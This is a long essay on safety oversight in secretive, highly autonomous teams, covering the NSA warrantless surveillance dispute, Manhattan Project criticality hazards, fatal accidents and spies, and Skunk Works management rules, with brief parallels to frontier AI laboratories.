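# Safety oversight in small, secret and highly autonomous teams, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI laboratories

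## What secrecy does to safety oversight

Safety oversight means finding out whether a dangerous project is causing serious harm, or is about to, and getting it changed or halted if so. Much of the oversight of airlines and hospitals comes from outsiders, including inspectors, regulators who read the records, and injured people who sue. Secret projects get little outside oversight, yet they produced some of the most dangerous technologies of the past century, including the atomic bomb, military spy aircraft and biological warfare agents. The teams were often small and highly skilled, and their leaders settled most questions themselves, including many about safety. More recently, some companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have also run closed projects.

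Secrecy and oversight conflict because a reviewer has to know about a hazard to judge it, and each additional person who knows might leak it. A project leader can therefore refuse a reviewer on security grounds, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is sincere.

### How secret projects control who knows

The basic technique of secrecy is compartmentalization, which means dividing a project so that each person knows only what their own task requires. A machinist can cut a part to a drawing without learning what the part is for. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, pioneered or refined the practice and became the model for later secret programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

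Under *Executive Order 13526* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), a person with a United States security clearance may see classified information only if they have also signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know". The most sensitive programs also require each person to be formally "read in", which means getting approval, hearing a briefing and signing an acknowledgement. Colleagues with the same clearance who have not been read in may not know that the program exists.

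A special access program is a government program with tighter access rules than ordinary classification. The Department of Energy's *Special Access Program (SAP)*, a short official definition, includes a list of the people given access among the possible extra controls. Under the executive order governing these programs, only a handful of senior officials can create one unless the president authorizes otherwise. They must find either that a statute requires the program, or that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules cannot protect it. The order also requires that the number of people with regular access be "reasonably small".

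Other things being equal, small, autonomous teams leak less. They are also faster, because they have fewer people to consult and fewer approvals to collect, and when one leader runs the whole effort, everyone knows who is accountable for it. An extra reviewer adds another person who could leak, slows decisions, and divides responsibility for the result. Someone who has built a team around these advantages will tend to see a safety reviewer as a drawback in all three respects, even while agreeing that safety matters.

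### Review, audit and the watch on insiders

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and a project can do one well while neglecting another. In an internal safety review, people inside the organization check for hazards, whether or not they report to the project's leader. An external audit is done by people the organization neither employs nor can dismiss. Both look for dangers in the work itself. Insider-risk control is meant to stop people with legitimate access from leaking, stealing, sabotaging or causing harm through carelessness. It relies on measures such as locks and vetting, which don't make a badly designed experiment safer.

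All of these jobs need information. A safety reviewer needs the design, the test results and reports of near misses, and an insider-risk officer needs records of who opened which file or entered which room. Secrecy can cut off this information completely, by keeping the reviewer off the access list. It can also cut off only part of it, which is harder to notice. A reviewer who gets a summary from the project team may sign off on a description that leaves out the dangerous part.

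Secrecy makes competent reviewers harder to find because few people have access to the work. Project leaders want the best specialists as builders, and specialists outside the project cannot read or criticize the work, so the reviewer may be a generalist who has to ask the builders what the results mean. Reviewers are also less independent if the project's leader decides who gets access, because the leader is then choosing the reviewers. Insider-risk officers have a similar problem when the person they should be watching is in charge of the project.

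Secrecy also affects stop authority, the power to halt work on safety grounds without the project leader's consent. Secret programs often have a patron high in the government or company, and few people on the access list can overrule that patron. A reviewer without stop authority can still object, but only to someone else on the access list, who may already have approved the work. In an open project, the reviewer could also go to a regulator, a court, a professional body or a newspaper.

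American law provides for outside oversight of special access programs but lets officials restrict it. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system across the executive branch, has a right of access to these programs. Under the executive order in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, an agency head may limit that access to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone in extraordinarily sensitive cases. The office also has many other responsibilities, and it made only five on-site inspections of federal agencies in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

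Congress is in a similar position. Under *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may not start a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the committees that handle defense policy and spending. But the secretary of defense may leave details out of the reports to those committees if including them would harm national security, in which case the details go only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. According to a note to the statute, the duty to send annual reports on these programs ended on December 31, 2021.

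### The warrantless surveillance program

A surveillance program that began in October 2001 shows how secrecy can affect oversight. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect certain international calls and messages without a court order when one party appeared to belong to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 ordinarily required an order from a special court. Joel Brenner's *Reflections on the IG’s Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* describes another part of the program, the bulk collection of records showing who in the United States had telephoned whom and for how long. The hazard was unlawful spying on citizens, so the most important reviewers were lawyers, who needed the same things as reviewers of explosives or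 reactors.

Congress later ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to examine the program. They interviewed about 200 people and published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* in July 2009. The full report was classified, and a partly declassified version came out only in 2015, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2019).

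From October 2001 until May 2003, only three people in the Justice Department outside the FBI were cleared to know about the program. They were Attorney General John Ashcroft, the intelligence lawyer James Baker, and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Yoo wrote the legal opinions that supported the program, but his supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know about it. According to Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, the president decided whether to clear each person. Ashcroft asked for the deputy attorney general and his own chief of staff to be cleared as well, but his request was not granted.

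The program did have a review procedure. The president renewed the program about every 45 days, each time with an assessment of the terrorist threat and a certification that the program was legal. But according to the Offices of Inspectors General, the people involved relied heavily on one another's signatures. Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program, before Yoo had written an opinion. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. The CIA analysts who wrote the early threat assessments had not been told about the program and did not know what the assessments were for. If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions, and no director of central intelligence ever withheld a signature.

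Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin took over as the attorney general's adviser on the program, and in October Jack Goldsmith replaced Bybee as head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Philbin persuaded the White House to give Goldsmith access to the program. The two lawyers soon found serious problems in Yoo's opinions. Yoo had argued that the 1978 law did not apply to wartime operations, but had not mentioned that it allowed surveillance without a warrant for the first 15 days after a declaration of war. That provision suggested that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. The opinions also did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, so they could not show that those activities were legal.

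The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on a single lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate", and that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was "at a minimum" factually flawed. The inspector general also concluded that the White House's control of access undermined the department's ability to do its job. Brenner, the NSA's inspector general from 2002 to 2006, adds that he, the agency's director and its general counsel could not see Yoo's opinion either, although they were the people who could have said whether it described the collection correctly.

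The dispute peaked in March 2004. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, had by then been briefed on the program and shared the lawyers' concerns. Ashcroft agreed with them on March 4 and was hospitalized with a serious illness the same day, leaving Comey in charge. On March 6 Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that certain activities should stop. Four days later Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. According to Comey, Ashcroft repeated the legal concerns and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the program the next morning anyway, with Gonzales certifying it in place of the Justice Department.

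Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. Mueller told Bush on March 12 that he was considering resigning if ordered to continue without the attorney general's agreement. Comey also saw Bush that day and came away thinking that the president had not been fully informed of the department's objections. On March 17 Bush modified some of the activities and discontinued others that the department considered legally unsupported.

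The Offices of Inspectors General do not say what changed the president's mind, though the prospect of losing the FBI director and the top of the Justice Department must have influenced him. The lawyers had no authority to stop the program. No law required the Justice Department's certification, and when the department refused to give it, the White House went ahead without it. The lawyers could then only persuade or resign, and resignation works best for senior people whose departure would be noticed. Brenner similarly argues that an inspector general who cannot afford to quit is not independent, regardless of the statute.

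Review went better inside the NSA. Brenner and two colleagues asked for written rules, limits on how long the agency kept data, and a record of who had approved each interception and why. They started while the program was running, because an auditor who arrives years later cannot examine data that nobody kept. The NSA inspector general's office eventually reported no evidence of intentional misuse. But the review checked whether staff were following the president's order and could not determine whether the order was lawful.

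Even that check required breaking a rule. Hayden let Brenner read the authorizations but not copy them. Brenner copied them anyway, reasoning that no one could oversee a program without a record of its terms. Insider-risk staff look for this kind of unauthorized copying of top-secret documents.

Even fewer people outside the executive branch knew about the program. On the surveillance court, only the presiding judge knew until January 2006. The NSA counted about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007, 17 of them before the press revealed the program in December 2005. Hayden recalled that nobody at these briefings ever suggested stopping the program. When the White House called in congressional leaders on March 10, 2004 to discuss the dispute, it invited no one from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders' consensus was to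 continue, but three of them publicly denied this. Legislators provide weak external oversight when they hear only from a program's supporters and cannot consult their own experts.

There were still serious reasons for the secrecy. Intelligence officials considered the ordinary court process too slow for the emergency, and Brenner, though a critic, thinks the fear of alerting enemies "was not foolish". He also defends the need-to-know principle, arguing that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked large quantities of classified material in 2010 and 2013, could take so much partly because agencies had put secrets into widely shared systems after 2001. But giving a few more lawyers access is very different from opening a database to thousands of people. The tight restrictions also hampered the program itself. CIA officials complained that too few working-level staff had access to make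 full use of what it collected.

### From government secrets to frontier AI

Frontier AI raises the same problem in private companies. A model's weights, the numbers from training that determine how it behaves, are extremely valuable, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Governments want the weights protected too. One aim of an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Secrecy also matters during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model it has not released. A powerful system may be writing software or running experiments inside a company before any customer or outside researcher has seen it. Few people understand the newest systems well enough to judge them, and many of those who do work for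 the developers, so a reviewer who is both competent and independent is hard to find.

The same questions apply to a bomb laboratory, an aircraft workshop and an AI company: who reviewed safety and whether they could stop the work, whether outsiders got in, how the project handled its own insiders, and what went wrong. The last is often the hardest to answer, because a project that hides its work can also hide its accidents. A clean public record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a secret team than for an airline.

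## The Manhattan Project: criticality, the Trinity test and the spies

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The project made uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington; either material could fuel a bomb. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. The project cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war and employed far too many people to count as a small team. But Los Alamos was small next to the factories, and its scientists largely checked their own work. Some recent proposals for a government AI project take it as their model.

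### Groves's rules and the Los Alamos exception

Groves made compartmentalization the rule for the whole project, with no general exception for scientists. He considered their contribution crucial but saw it as one of many critical components, according to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995). At Oak Ridge, the chemist William Wilcox had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. Many employees learned what they had been working on when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010).

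The scientists whom Oppenheimer was recruiting objected to working this way, for reasons given in *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's own record of the period (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). Nobody could list the technical problems in advance, and the bomb had to be ready by the time the factories had produced enough material for it. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve the problems together, which meant talking freely. Many of the recruits had also done other war research and had come to dislike its restrictions.

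Los Alamos therefore allowed open discussion among its scientists and relied on their isolation from everyone else. It stood on a mesa that was hard to reach except by a few roads and canyons. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the scientists' wish to talk freely strengthened the Army's case for a remote site, because staff who rarely met outsiders would have fewer chances to reveal secrets by accident. Safety was also a factor in choosing the site, according to *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, a chapter of the government's first public account of the project. Army censors read the mail under a nominally voluntary arrangement.

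Even some people working at Los Alamos knew little about the project. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who led a group of theorists there, describes the young Army recruits who ran the laboratory's punched-card calculating machines. They were computing how much energy a bomb would release, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got special permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work. The recruits began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman attributes the improvement to the explanation, but he had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the group, and the recruits had learned to run several problems at once.

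### Water and slow neutrons at Oak Ridge

This kind of ignorance was dangerous at Oak Ridge. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. With enough material close together, this chain reaction sustains itself. The smallest amount that can sustain it is the critical mass, which depends partly on what surrounds the material. Water reduces the critical mass sharply because its hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. If a tank of uranium solution becomes critical by mistake, known as a criticality accident, it will not explode like a bomb, but the burst of radiation can kill people nearby.

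The Oak Ridge plants handled uranium in solution, and according to Feynman the staff knew none of this. The senior people knew that they were separating one kind of uranium from another, but not how a bomb worked. The Army had considered the danger, and knew that a bomb needed roughly 20 kilograms of purified uranium, more than the plant would ever hold. But it did not know that water cut the dangerous amount, by Feynman's estimate, to between a tenth and a hundredth of what a bomb required.

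Los Alamos discovered the problem by chance. Oak Ridge kept making mistakes in measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and written instructions didn't help. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they meant to handle the purified material the same way. They said they did, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The Army then complained that letting information into the plant had upset everyone.

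Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely sit together. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy was to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks had to be treated as one. The remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes further apart.

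Feynman still needed permission to explain any of this. The colonel in charge sent word that Feynman should tell the staff what to do without telling them how neutrons work. He answered that people could not obey such rules unless they understood them. He also said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its conditions were met, a line Oppenheimer had given him in case the right people were kept out of the meeting. The colonel thought for about five minutes and agreed.

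Los Alamos had no authority to stop work at Oak Ridge, but it could refuse to share the blame for an accident, and the colonel presumably did not want to take the blame alone. The explanation also achieved more than a list of rules would have, because it led the Oak Ridge engineers to set up groups to make their own calculations and to begin redesigning the plant.

A few months later they asked Feynman to review the new design, which was supposed to remain safe if any one valve stuck. He could not read the blueprints and was too embarrassed to say so. To find out whether a certain symbol meant a valve, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes back and forth and told him he had found a flaw. The discovery depended on luck and on engineers who by then understood the hazard well enough to follow up a vague question.

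Feynman tells all this as a comic story, with dialogue from memory, and he may have embellished the details over the years. *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of his work on electronic amplifiers, also reports that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge as a safety supervisor, but this may be based on Feynman's own account.

Secrecy was only part of the reason the plant's staff knew so little about criticality. In a short history written for *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a course manual edited by Schlesser (1992), the Los Alamos criticality specialist Hugh Paxton points out that the wartime plants had to be designed without guidance on criticality, because the experiments required enriched uranium and plutonium that did not yet exist. At Hanford, generous margins in the fuel-processing plant allowed cautious operation until better figures arrived. Oak Ridge could not have had precise limits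 at the start, even without the secrecy rules. But the effect of water on neutrons was elementary knowledge at Los Alamos, and only the secrecy rules kept it from the people handling the solution.

### Who reviewed the project

The project brought in reviewers mostly to judge whether its methods would work. One of its few high-level safety reviews was prompted by a discovery in November 1942. The committee of scientists overseeing the uranium research learned that Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, was building the first experimental reactor at Stagg Field, in the middle of Chicago. He had told neither the committee nor Groves. Nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and committee members imagined one running out of control in a crowded city.

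Calculations by Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge of the reactor, offered reasonable assurance. Groves and a group of scientists, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, spent several days satisfying themselves that the danger was small. The reactor started on December 2 at a power of half a watt. The reviewers were highly competent, and they turned out to be right. But they all belonged to the project and wanted it to succeed, and the people who lived near Stagg Field had no say.

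Groves also appointed a final review committee that month under Warren K. Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with three representatives of the chemical company DuPont. In two weeks they visited the main research groups in New York, Chicago and Berkeley. They were willing to disagree with powerful people such as Lawrence, who argued passionately for his electromagnetic method of separating uranium. They recommended building only a small plant for it, which led to a compromise. Another committee reported on the Los Alamos program soon after the laboratory opened, according to Hawkins and colleagues. These reviews brought in outside expertise, but they were not full external audits, because Groves chose the Lewis committee himself and was recruiting DuPont to build the plutonium plant.

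Congress provided even less oversight. The Federation of American Scientists lists "minimal notification to Congress" among the project's practices. A few congressional leaders learned about the bomb during the war, but most members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in military spending, dropped an inquiry into the project's plants at the request of the secretary of war. The Department of Energy calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" for Groves because it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him. He used that freedom to move fast. The project skipped pilot plants and froze factory designs before the research was finished, which caused repeated shutdowns during trial runs.

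### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The worst accident anyone on the project considered was the destruction of the atmosphere. Air is about four-fifths nitrogen. If a bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument against this in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, which nobody had measured, so they assumed the worst wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, the most they thought plausible.

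The air loses energy mainly through its electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as radiation. Most of this radiation escapes instead of heating the air further, because air is so transparent to it. The report calls the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the safety factor. If the factor is above one, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it, and the reactions die out.

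Konopinski and his colleagues found that the factor stayed above one at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, to roughly two near 10 million electron volts, or about 100 billion degrees, a temperature they thought hardly possible. To start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 meters in radius, because the reaction products would escape a smaller one before giving up their energy. That would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. Even then, radiation crossing such a large ball would pick up more energy from the electrons on its way out, which would increase the losses.

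"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It also noted that a reaction that died out after a few hundred meters might still spread enough radioactive contamination to be catastrophic worldwide.

The report came too late to be a safety review of the first bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, the year after the first test, so the decision to go ahead must have rested on earlier versions of the calculation. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Teller assigned the problem to Konopinski, whose papers on it put the question "really at rest". The Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes the interview.

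All of these people worked on the bomb, and Teller both commissioned the calculation and signed the report. No outside body is known to have checked it before the test. Assuming the worst was a sensible but partial substitute for outside criticism. It protects against errors in known quantities but does little about a reaction that nobody on the team has thought of, which is where a fresh reader is most useful.

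The first bomb test, named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. An immediate danger was fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion near the ground throws into the air. In May the laboratory had blown up about 100 tons of TNT with some radioactive material in it, partly to see how contamination would spread. For Trinity, the Army sent out teams to measure radiation and kept soldiers and vehicles ready to evacuate nearby residents. The project's own observers knew what was coming and had dark glasses, but the Army did not warn the residents because a warning would have given away the test. The residents therefore depended entirely on the Army to decide when to move them.

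### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Theorists could not yet calculate critical masses accurately, so Los Alamos had to measure them. Experimenters brought pieces of uranium or plutonium together until a chain reaction was almost self-sustaining. They often surrounded the metal with a reflector, a layer of material that bounces escaping neutrons back in, so that less metal was needed.

*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a technical history, describes four accidents in this work. The first two happened before the war ended. In February 1945 a machine designed to produce brief bursts of fission produced a much larger one than intended, and the uranium blistered and swelled. In June water leaked into a box of uranium metal while experimenters were filling the tank around it, and the uranium became critical before the tank was full. The accident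 exposed people to radiation but killed no one, and the laboratory used the same uranium again three days later. Nobody at the time classed either event as a criticality accident.

On August 21, 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks by hand to build a reflector around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. Only a security guard was with him. As he held the last brick over the stack, the neutron counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. Daghlian quickly pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had received a dose of about 510 rem. Without treatment, 400 to 500 rem kills about half the people who receive it. Daghlian died 28 days later. The guard received about 50 rem.

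Accounts differ on whether Daghlian broke a rule by working alone. The physicist who led the critical assemblies group before Louis Slotin recalls in *Critical Assemblies* (2021) that working alone was against the rules, but Malenfant's *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (1996) suggests that the laboratory banned it only after the accident. Experimenters continued to assemble plutonium by hand afterwards.

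Slotin, who took over the group, was known for taking risks. At Oak Ridge, he had spent a weekend swimming in a reactor pool to repair an experiment underwater, according to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021). Fermi warned him that he had perhaps an even chance of surviving his work at Los Alamos. Slotin, rather shaken, told his predecessor about the warning.

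Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room, wrote the best account of what happened next in a memorandum a week later, which Malenfant reprints. On May 21, 1946, a colleague, Alvin Graves, asked Slotin to demonstrate a critical assembly because he planned to do experiments while Slotin was away. Slotin remembered there were plutonium cores in the building and said he could do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it was going to be that quick, and went on with his own work.

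Slotin used the core from Daghlian's accident, with a beryllium reflector in two halves. He lowered the top half until one edge touched the bottom half, holding the other edge up with the tip of a screwdriver. The top half slipped and closed over the core. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw the top half off, probably in less than half a second, but his dose was about 2,100 rem and he died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem, and all recovered.

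Schreiber did not think Slotin had been negligent. The instruments were running, there were enough observers, and Slotin had put in wedges to stop the top half from falling, but the wedges failed. The existing rules had been "nominally complied with". Schreiber wrote that nearly everyone in the room knew enough to object, and that by keeping quiet they had agreed to the procedure.

He therefore doubted that new rules would be enough. He had just watched a room full of experts fail to speak up, and he proposed a form of stop authority. Experimenters would send a detailed plan of each new assembly to several responsible people, any one of whom could veto it, and observers at the experiment would have the job of stopping anything they considered hazardous. He also suggested transferring people to other work as soon as the experiments stopped making them nervous.

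This time the laboratory changed its methods. The deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory had built a facility for remote control. The new protocol allowed people to stay near an experiment only if it would take several independent and improbable failures to make it critical. It also required written procedures, a prediction of the critical point from safer measurements, and two independent devices that could each stop the reaction.

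Both *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* and Paxton attribute the earlier methods to wartime urgency. This is a reasonable explanation for the first two accidents, since thousands of soldiers were dying every day in 1945 and a delay in the laboratory might have prolonged the war. It explains the two deaths less well. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin died nine months after the war ended. By then the laboratory was preparing for summer bomb tests in the Pacific, but Slotin's demonstration for a colleague could have waited.

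The laboratory also had safer methods. Some of its uranium experiments in 1944 and 1945 had used a machine that shut down automatically when the neutron count rose too high. In others, according to Malenfant, the observers stood behind a concrete wall. Schreiber believed that no automatic device he had seen could have reacted fast enough to prevent Slotin's accident, but distance would have saved Slotin's life.

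The laboratory probably learned too little from Daghlian's death because it took the lesson to be that nobody should work alone. Slotin had several people with him, so he satisfied that rule. The laboratory also had little evidence, since the guard had not seen what happened and Daghlian had taken the assembly apart. Malenfant goes further and calls the management negligent for failing to introduce effective controls after the earlier accidents. He was writing fifty years later, in the format of a modern incident report, and applying modern standards, but the charge is hard to dismiss for the months after August 1945, when the war was over and the managers knew that the method could kill.

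Secrecy contributed less to these deaths than to the danger at Oak Ridge. Slotin and his colleagues understood the physics and could discuss it freely, but no one had the job of questioning Slotin's methods, however skilled he was. Secrecy did keep out external inspectors, who might have asked after Daghlian's death why people were still assembling plutonium by hand. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the weapons laboratories until decades later. But the laboratory could have appointed an independent reviewer from its own staff without revealing any secrets, and Schreiber asked for something very close to that in his memorandum.

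### Leaks and spies

The project put far more effort into watching its people than into inspecting its experiments. Its security agents handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information to unauthorized people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. According to its official history, the project relied mainly on patriotism and loyalty to the troops to keep its secrets.

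Physical security at Los Alamos was poor at first. Feynman recalls that the laboratory kept its bomb research in wooden filing cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and that a person could tip a cabinet back and pull papers out through the bottom. He complained at meetings and picked the locks to prove his point. When Teller said he kept his most important secrets in his desk, Feynman slipped out of the meeting and emptied the drawer from underneath. The laboratory later bought cabinets with combination locks, which Feynman also learned to open. After the war he opened nine cabinets that held copies of every document in the Los Alamos library and all had the same combination, taken from a well-known mathematical constant.

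The spies who did the most damage had legitimate access to the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, came to the United States with the British scientists on the project. Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. David Greenglass was an Army machinist there. All three gave information to the Soviet Union, and none was caught during the war.

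There had been warning signs. Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany, and Hall was a communist who had worked as a labor organizer in college. But the project badly needed talented people, and responsibility for catching spies was divided among several agencies. The Americans also relied on the British to vet Fuchs.

Political background was not a very good guide to who would spy. David Hawkins, who wrote the first volume of the laboratory's official history, had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940, and Oppenheimer recruited him anyway, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Hawkins is not among the known spies. Feynman recalled that Army investigators woke a young colleague, John Kemeny, in the middle of the night and questioned him under bright lights because they suspected that his father was a communist. Feynman also once borrowed a car from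 Fuchs, a friend from his dormitory, and later learned that Fuchs had been using it to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

Fuchs and Hall acted mainly out of conviction. In 1944, at 19, Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered his help. He said the Soviet Union ought to keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it after the war. A security system that relied on loyalty could do little to restrain people who believed they owed their loyalty elsewhere.

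American codebreakers identified both men after the war from Soviet intelligence messages. Fuchs confessed in 1950, apparently believing that he could keep his job at the British nuclear laboratory. Hall admitted nothing under questioning. The United States did not want to reveal that it could read the messages, so it never prosecuted him.

The most valuable information the Soviet Union obtained was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical. Two spies supplied the design separately, which helped convince Soviet scientists that it was not a trick, and they copied it for their first bomb. Greenglass added a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. The Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without spies, but they saved it time.

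Compartmentalization did not protect the rest of the project from spies. Fuchs and Hall both passed on methods of separating uranium, which was Oak Ridge's work. The engineer Russell McNutt supplied designs for an Oak Ridge plant, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over a tiny sample of uranium-235. Altogether, spies sent the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. Compartmentalization probably did limit what any one person could give away, since a spy at Oak Ridge who knew nothing about the bomb could not describe it. The Soviet Union got around this by having sources in several places.

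Stricter compartmentalization inside Los Alamos might have kept the complete bomb design from Hall, who was very junior. It would have been much harder to apply to Fuchs, whose theoretical work helped make the plutonium bomb possible and required him to know how it worked.

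## Secret military aircraft: the Skunk Works, the Navy's A-12 and Groom Lake

The engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson founded the Skunk Works, an aircraft workshop at the Lockheed company in Burbank, California, in 1943. Unlike Los Alamos, which was a small laboratory inside a huge project, it was small at every level. Its best-known aircraft are the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, which is very hard to detect by radar. Johnson was happy to explain his methods. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* quotes him as saying, "What the Skunk Works does is secret. How it does it is not," though he complained that other people seldom followed his advice.

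### Kelly Johnson's rules

Johnson set out his advice in 14 rules, which *Skunk Works* (Sadki, 2015) dates to 1954. According to *Kelly Johnson's Skunk Work Rules*, the manager was to have "practically complete control of his program in all aspects" and report to a division president or someone higher. Johnson wanted to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual. Security staff were to keep outsiders away. Engineers' pay was not to depend on how many people they supervised, so nobody had to build up a department to earn a raise.

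Johnson also cut back on paperwork and inspection. He wanted as few reports as possible, told subcontractors to do more of the basic inspection themselves, and objected to inspecting the same thing twice. This saved time and money, but a second inspector sometimes catches what the first one missed.

Other rules provided a kind of oversight. The military customer had to set up a small, strong project office to match Lockheed's, and the two offices were to trust each other and talk every day. Lockheed was to review its spending and the projected total cost each month, so that an overrun would not surprise the customer. Engineers had to record important work thoroughly. Lockheed was to make the early test flights itself, because Johnson thought that designers who never tested their aircraft would lose the ability to design them.

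One of Johnson's most useful rules concerned military specifications, the government's detailed requirements for equipment. He recommended a written section listing the important specifications that an aircraft would deliberately not meet, and why, according to FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*. Reviewers can challenge an exception on a list much more easily than they can find one that was left out.

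Johnson had replaced several layers of checking with a few well-informed people in constant contact. They were well placed to learn whether an aircraft would fly, when it would be ready and what it would cost. But the officials in the customer's office wanted the aircraft as much as Lockheed did, so they were not external auditors. None of the 14 rules made anyone responsible for the health of the people in the workshop.

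### Aircraft, crashes and sick workers

The method produced aircraft quickly. Johnson's team designed and built the XP-80, an early jet fighter, in 143 days, a week less than the Army required, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*. The formal contract arrived four months after work had begun. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson and led the Skunk Works' development of stealth aircraft, wrote in *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* that Johnson played a leading role in designing more than forty aircraft. The Pentagon wanted two stealth prototypes for $20 million, and Rich had to ask Lockheed's executives for another $10 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*.

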